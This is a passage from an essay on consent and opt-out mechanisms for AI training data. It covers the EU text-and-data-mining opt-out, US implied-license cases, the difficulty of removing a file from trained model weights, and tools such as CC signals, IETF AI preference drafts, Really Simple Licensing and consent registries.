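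The directive lets rights holders opt out, so an employer who owns the code can do so and the programmer can't. Opting out is also awkward for people who publish on someone else's site. The usual way to tell crawlers to stay away is robots.txt, a file at the top level of a website, and a programmer with a repository on GitHub can't edit GitHub's. EU countries had until June 2021, the month GitHub previewed Copilot, to adopt the rule, so anyone who had abandoned a project before then had no reason to reserve their rights. An AI company that relies on Article 4 doesn't need to claim that such people agreed.

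In the United States, a company might argue that website owners license their work by staying silent. *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (Pomerantz, 2025) considers whether judges could find such a license when an owner fails to block AI crawlers. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a blogger sued over the copies of his pages that Google stored and showed to searchers. The court held that he had licensed the copying because he knew a standard tag would have prevented it and chose not to use it. A Pennsylvania court reached the same result two years later in *Parker v. Yahoo!*, where an author knew about robots.txt and hadn't used it.

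Other courts refused to go that far. In 2013 the Associated Press won against Meltwater, a news-monitoring company that republished excerpts from AP articles. The judge held that failing to block a crawler doesn't show an intention to permit copying, and that it would be unfair to make every copyright holder take technical precautions. Meltwater had also reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions, so using them might not have stopped it. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit held that letting search engines index a blog did not license another company to republish the blog's articles from a news feed.

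Pomerantz concludes that online silence can amount to a license if industry practice clearly tells owners that inaction may count as permission, and if the owner knew how to object and chose not to. As tools for refusing AI training become standard, judges may find that both conditions hold. One obstacle, Pomerantz notes, is that search engines tend to help the sites they copy, while an AI model may compete with those sites.

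Neither condition held for the 2012 developer, at least before 2021. Even for a website owner in 2026, the second condition requires roughly what the choir example does, so an implied license of this kind would be fairly good evidence of consent. It would also cover few people, because the company would have to show what a particular owner knew, and it can't learn that from a missing file.

Opt-out systems are sometimes compared with presumed consent in organ donation, where doctors may treat people who never registered an objection as willing donors. In the early 2000s, Germany asked people to sign up and could count only about one person in eight as a donor, while Austria presumed consent and could count nearly everyone. Attitudes in the two countries can't have differed that much, so most people in both had apparently just left the default alone. A low opt-out rate in a dataset may likewise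 reflect inaction rather than consent.

Presumed consent for organ donation has safeguards that AI datasets lack. England adopted it in 2020 after a year of public notice. The law excludes children, recent arrivals and people who could not have understood the change, and nurses still talk to the family. People can opt out through one national register, whereas a programmer would have to find the opt-out list for every dataset. Most of the programmers can also still be asked, unlike a dead patient. The comparison favors AI companies only in that training on a spreadsheet library is a much smaller imposition than removing a kidney.

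### Withdrawal after training

OpenStreetMap could honor a refusal because its database keeps each road as a separate item, with a record of who drew it. A model has no such items. Suppose training starts with weights w₀ and uses the developer's file x, followed by another file y. Writing g(w, x) for the change that file x calls for when the weights are w, and η for the step size, the two updates are

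w₁ = w₀ − η · g(w₀, x)

w₂ = w₁ − η · g(w₁, y)

Even if the company had saved the first change and undid it, the weights would be w₀ − η · g(w₁, y). A model that had never been trained on her file would have w₀ − η · g(w₀, y). These differ because the update for y was computed from weights that her file had already changed, and the difference affects every later step.

The only certain way to remove the file is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Engineers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a removal request requires retraining only one of them, but the combined system is usually worse than one model trained on everything. They can also train the finished model a little further to make it bad at reproducing the file. That is much cheaper, but it is hard to prove that nothing of the file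 remains, and the extra training can make the model worse at handling similar code. Hughes and colleagues called removal from trained weights an open technical problem in 2023.

Retraining a model without a small library would be mostly symbolic, since the new model would behave almost exactly like the old one. A developer who objects to the model printing her code can get most of what she wants from an output filter. But if she objects to having helped build the product at all, she can't undo that, as the NixOS contributor seems to have accepted. In the thread, someone doubts that removal is worth the effort when commercial models have surely trained on the code already. The contributor replies that there is no harm in asking, and that at best future models won't use the code.

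Opting out of one dataset can affect many models. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Nvidia and JetBrains have trained on earlier versions of The Stack, and Xu and colleagues report that the open model OLMo 2 was trained on it too. When a repository is removed, everyone who trains on the new version gets the dataset without it. But people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode can email them about a new version but can't make them delete the old one.

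A complaint by the programmer arborelia in *Legal issue(s)* shows how an opt-out request can come too late. The lookup tool reported that arborelia's code was gone from version 2.1 of The Stack, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, on which BigCode had trained its StarCoder2 model. If the training came before the newer release, nobody broke the rule about updating, but the request had no effect on the model. The request also went only to the maintainers of The Stack. A company that runs its own crawler can copy the same repository from GitHub the next day without learning that its author has objected.

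## Recording contributors' wishes about training

An author who objects to training today usually has to find out which datasets include the work and write to the people who run them. Recording the author's wishes at publication would be simpler. Suppose the developer of the spreadsheet library, who now knows about code models, releases a second library in December 2026, for reading calendar files. She is happy for universities to train on her code, and for anyone else to do so if they release the resulting model openly, but she doesn't want it in a closed commercial product. She also thinks she may change her mind in a few years. These are fairly ordinary wishes, but the MIT License, the GPL and the Creative Commons licenses give her no way to state them.

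### What a company would need to know

A programmer who wrote and owns a software library can state her own wishes about training, but for many works an employer, a publisher or a website makes the statement instead. A company that wants to respect contributors' wishes therefore needs to know who made the statement. A good record would name that party and describe its connection with the work.

The options also have to match what people object to. With only a yes or no to "AI", the developer would have to either shut out the universities or let everyone in. She needs options for who trains the model and whether they release it. But each extra option makes the form longer, and more people will leave it at the default.

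A record of a programmer's wishes about training has to stay with her code, because other programmers will copy her library into their own projects and crawlers will find it there. She should be able to change the record, though a change could affect only later training. Each version should have a date, so that anyone can see which one was in place when a company copied the file. Somebody outside the company also has to be able to check what it trained on, because otherwise she can't tell whether it followed her wishes.

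### CC signals

In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC signals, which would let the keeper of a large collection set conditions for AI developers. All four versions asked for credit, and three also asked for one other thing, which was a contribution to the collection's keeper, a contribution to the wider commons, or that the AI system be open. Developers would decide in good faith how much to contribute, according to their means. Creative Commons called this "defining manners for machines" and relied on developers to comply willingly, as most people do with its licenses.

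The version that required an open system was close to what the developer wants, but nobody could use CC signals to refuse training altogether. heise online's *No ban planned* reported that comments on the project's GitHub page were almost all critical. That August, Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* summarized responses from hundreds of people. Many asked why there was no opt-out, and others doubted that polite requests would work on companies that had ignored licenses and robots.txt. Creative Commons answered that it had designed the signals for holders of large open datasets rather than individual creators.

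A collection may contain the work of thousands of people, and Creative Commons left it to the collection's keeper to consult them. Wikipedia's license vote showed that a community can decide something many of its members never agreed to. A signal on such a collection would show what its keeper wanted and perhaps what most active members wanted.

In May 2026 Creative Commons announced a shift "from expressing preferences to rebalancing power". It now wants to require credit, at least from systems that look up documents while answering, since these can track which pages they used. It supports opt-outs that leave room for research and preservation. It is designing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set enforceable terms for access to whole collections, with stricter terms for those who copy in bulk. It planned to start pilots within the year, but in November 2026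 it still described CC signals as a future project, so developers have no finished tool to apply.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. According to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group was due to finish its specifications that August, but in September it moved the date to August 2026. That date has also passed. The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carries a note that its contents don't reflect consensus.

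Keller and Thomson define two categories of use, AI model training and search. Training means using a file to change the weights of a model that generates synthetic content. Search means using a file to direct people to its location, without summarizing it. A site can allow or disallow each use, and if it does neither, its preference for that use is "unknown". IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) shows how a server can refuse training by sending "train-ai=n" with a page or putting it in robots.txt.

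The developer could use this vocabulary to refuse all training of generative models or to allow all of it. A photographer couldn't use the training category to keep pictures out of a face-recognition model, because such a model generates nothing. The group considered a broader category for AI use, but the think tank Open Future (2026), where Keller works, describes two positions on it that proved "irreconcilable". In March 2026 the group's chair said the group had dropped many contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). That probably made agreement easier, but it also removed some distinctions that contributors might care about most.

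On 30 October 2026, four of the largest AI companies, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a simpler method that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site can list a single name in robots.txt to refuse training by every participating company. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but all four companies plan to honor it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks that could make it the standard in practice.

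The single name spares sites from listing each company's crawlers separately and keeping the list up to date, as they have to now. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a study of about 500 publishers by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that half blocked no AI crawlers. Of those that blocked OpenAI's main crawler, 86% also blocked Anthropic's. Many of the other 14% probably hadn't updated their lists, though some may have had a reason to treat the two companies differently.

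However, the companies don't all give the signal the same meaning. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary commitment covering "foundational generative AI training", which may leave out later fine-tuning. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google, the signal will also stop Gemini from using a page as a source for its answers. So a site that uses the signal only because it objects to training will also stop being a source for Gemini's answers.

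Rijo also reports that from 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. A publisher who relies on them and misses the news will lose a refusal it had already recorded. People can rely on a contributor's record years later only if its meaning stays fixed, but here the companies reading the signals can change what they mean.

### Really Simple Licensing

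Of the current formats, Really Simple Licensing (RSL) comes closest to meeting the developer's needs. Publishers and technology companies wrote it, and a nonprofit maintains it. Under the RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), a line in robots.txt points to a machine-readable license file. The file can set different terms for training than for search or use in AI answers. It can limit permission to noncommercial or educational users, or to particular countries, and it can require credit, a contribution or payment. The developer could therefore permit the universities. To permit open models as well, she would have to point to a separate license with that condition.

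RSL also handles changes of mind unusually well. Its license files "are not permanent grants", and a crawler that relies on one must recheck it every 30 days, or at another interval the file sets. Publishers of images, music or e-books can put the license inside the work's own file, so that copies include it. Publishers can also require licensees to report how they used the work, which gives publishers something to check, though the licensees write the reports themselves.

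However, IPTC's *RSL — License* found RSL on only two of 502 publishers' sites, Bild and The Guardian. RSL also suits code on GitHub poorly, because developers can't edit GitHub's robots.txt or the headers its servers send, and a plain source file has no metadata field for a license. A developer could put an RSL file in her repository, but crawlers that follow the specification don't look for one there.

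RSL lets whoever declares a license affirm that they own, administer or are authorized to assert the rights. Reddit, which the RSL Collective lists as a supporter, could probably affirm this for its users' posts because of the license in its user agreement. The resulting record would be accurate about Reddit's authority but would not show what its users wanted.

### Licenses that restrict AI training

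The developer could instead write her conditions into the library's license. Several existing licenses set terms for AI, mostly for datasets, and Chandrasekhar describes some of them. The Montreal License separates research, internal use, selling a model's output and selling the model itself. A University of Pretoria license for African-language datasets requires users in rich countries to share benefits such as money or know-how. The Allen Institute for AI wrote a license that required people to report what they made from a dataset, and the institute kept a public list of violators. It applied the license to its Dolma training dataset, then switched to a more permissive license after users objected.

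These licenses set conditions on AI use without banning training altogether. A general ban is easy to write, and RSL has a standard term for one. But a license with a ban could not be labeled open source or Creative Commons, so most people who want a ban have to use custom wording. That wording puts some users off, so the developer would lose some of the users she wanted.

A software library's author who bans AI training in her license might not prevent it. A company relying on fair use could ignore the ban, and GitHub could train on the library under its own terms of service. Even careful dataset makers might miss the ban, because license-detection software may not recognize custom wording. Still, a no-training license is about the clearest evidence of refusal an author can leave, and it stays with every copy that keeps the license file.

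### Consent at the moment of generation

In the most detailed recent proposal, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (April 2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues suggest also asking for permission at a later stage. They argue that agreeing to training is a single choice that covers everything people later do with the model. They think opting out isn't much better, because nobody can find every copy of a work or every developer who might use it. Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, part of a group with a large music business, and their main example is music.

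One proposal would still ask artists about training, but would also check permission each time a user asks a model for something. Rights holders would enter their conditions in a database called the consent registry. A singer could allow people to imitate her voice but not to alter her songs. She could also limit her permission to a year or to certain kinds of sharing. Leaving a work out of the registry would count as refusing permission.

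When a user types a request, one AI agent identifies the people and works the request names. A second agent looks them up in the registry and compares the request with their conditions. If the request meets all of them, the system generates the output, logs it, and credits the rights holder, who may be paid. Rights holders can see who has asked about their work, and they can change or withdraw their consent.

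Hutiri and colleagues illustrate this with a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Their example follows a real pilot in which Grimes let people use the voice with their own material. The registry has no entry for the song, and Grimes hasn't agreed to let the voice be combined with other people's work, so the system refuses and suggests a request that would be allowed.

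In some ways this is closer to informed consent in medicine than any license is, because people agree to a described use and can stop later. But the check works only when a user names someone. Programmers usually ask a coding assistant for a function that reads dates, and rarely ask it to imitate a particular calendar library. Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody can get consent for generic requests like that. For the developer, and probably for most people whose work is in a training set, only the question about training would still matter.

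Hutiri and colleagues expect well-known artists to benefit most. They leave open who would run the registry and how co-owners would settle disagreements, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown how accurately agents could check requests. Enforcement would depend on companies running the agents on their own services. Anyone who downloaded a model's weights could run the model without the agents.

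### Whose preference, and who has to follow it

The table compares the tools, leaving out CC signals because it isn't finished.

| Tool | Who sets it | Choices about training | Stays with copies | Changing it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF drafts | The site's server | Allow or disallow | No | From the next crawl | Nobody |
| Shared robots.txt signal | The site's operator | Disallow | No | From the next crawl | Nobody |
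| RSL | Whoever declares the license | By user, country and payment | In some file formats | At the next required check | The publisher, from the licensee's reports |
| Consent registry | The rights holder | Yes or no, plus conditions on output | Works by name, so copies don't matter | At any time | The AI company's agents |
| Custom license | The copyright owner | Anything the owner writes | Yes, if people keep the license file | For later copies only | The owner, by suing |

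The tools that websites can use now mostly record the site's wishes. Keller and Thomson warn that nobody should assume whose preference a statement expresses unless it identifies its source. Whether contributors' wishes are recorded is partly the sites' choice. Under the IETF's drafts, a server can send a different preference with each page, so a forum could ask every user about training and send the answer with that user's posts, but nothing obliges it to ask.

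A site can also make exceptions to its own signal. Under the draft vocabulary, a contract that permits a use would normally override a signal against it. Reddit could use robots.txt to refuse training by all crawlers while selling the same posts to one company. A user who checked the file would think nobody could train on her posts.

People who want to refuse AI training often don't record a refusal. Hingle (2026), in *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, reports that 75% of 203 professional artists surveyed, mostly illustrators, wanted to block AI crawlers. Only a fraction of artists block them, even on platforms that offer the option, which Hingle blames on tools that are hard to use. The researchers recruited artists through Discord and professional networks, so 75% may be too high for artists in general. Still, the gap between what artists want and what they do is good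 evidence that a missing opt-out signal doesn't mean approval.

Keller and Thomson let whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it. In the EU, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force as a reservation of rights, and the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to respect such refusals. Elsewhere, authors depend mostly on goodwill. Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that bots obey robots.txt less as its instructions become stricter, and that some pose as bots that are allowed more access. They also cite researchers who found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text.

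None of these tools can show what people meant by the licenses they chose in the past. If Stack Overflow refused training in 2027, the refusal would cover the developer's 2012 answer from then on, but it would express only the company's wish. Copies already in datasets would stay there. Nobody will add a signal to an old website that is no longer maintained, so its preference will be "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on how companies should treat unknown preferences. A company could reasonably leave such works out, or it could rely on the old license.

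### The cost to researchers and the commons

Some supporters of open sharing worry that better tools for refusing AI training would do more harm than good. A draft submitted to the IETF in November 2025 argues that preference signals can "quietly restrict access, chill lawful uses" and fragment the open web. It mentions researchers, educators and people with disabilities, many of whom rely on software that collects or converts published material. A website may have trouble distinguishing a blind reader's software from a company's crawler.

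Cruder restrictions are already having this effect. Creative Commons points out in its May 2026 announcement that news sites' defenses against bots also keep out archivists, and that researchers suffered when X began charging for access to its data. The ACM, a society that publishes computing research, now recommends a license that bars commercial use and adaptations, partly to control AI use. Creative Commons thinks this license hurts human collaborators. A large AI company can pay for access or argue that it needs no permission, but a doctoral student may not be able to afford the fees or the lawyers.

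Finer control could help with this, because the calendar library's developer would rather allow universities than block everyone. It could also make things worse. People who now tolerate all reuse rather than not publish might refuse many uses if refusing took one click. RSL's payment terms could favor companies that can afford to pay, though the terms can also exempt noncommercial users.

Under the draft vocabulary, when one statement allows a use and another disallows it, the use is disallowed. This protects objectors, but a site's refusal also overrides an author who wants to be included. The NixOS contributor who hoped that models would learn from their code would have that wish overridden if their host refused training for everyone.

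Creative Commons wants opt-out tools, and any laws about them, to protect research, preservation and accessibility. That would address much of the worry that opt-outs could hinder these uses, and most contributors would probably accept it. But if a photographer recorded an objection to university research on her pictures, it could be overridden. There may be good public reasons for that, but the researchers would be acting without her consent.
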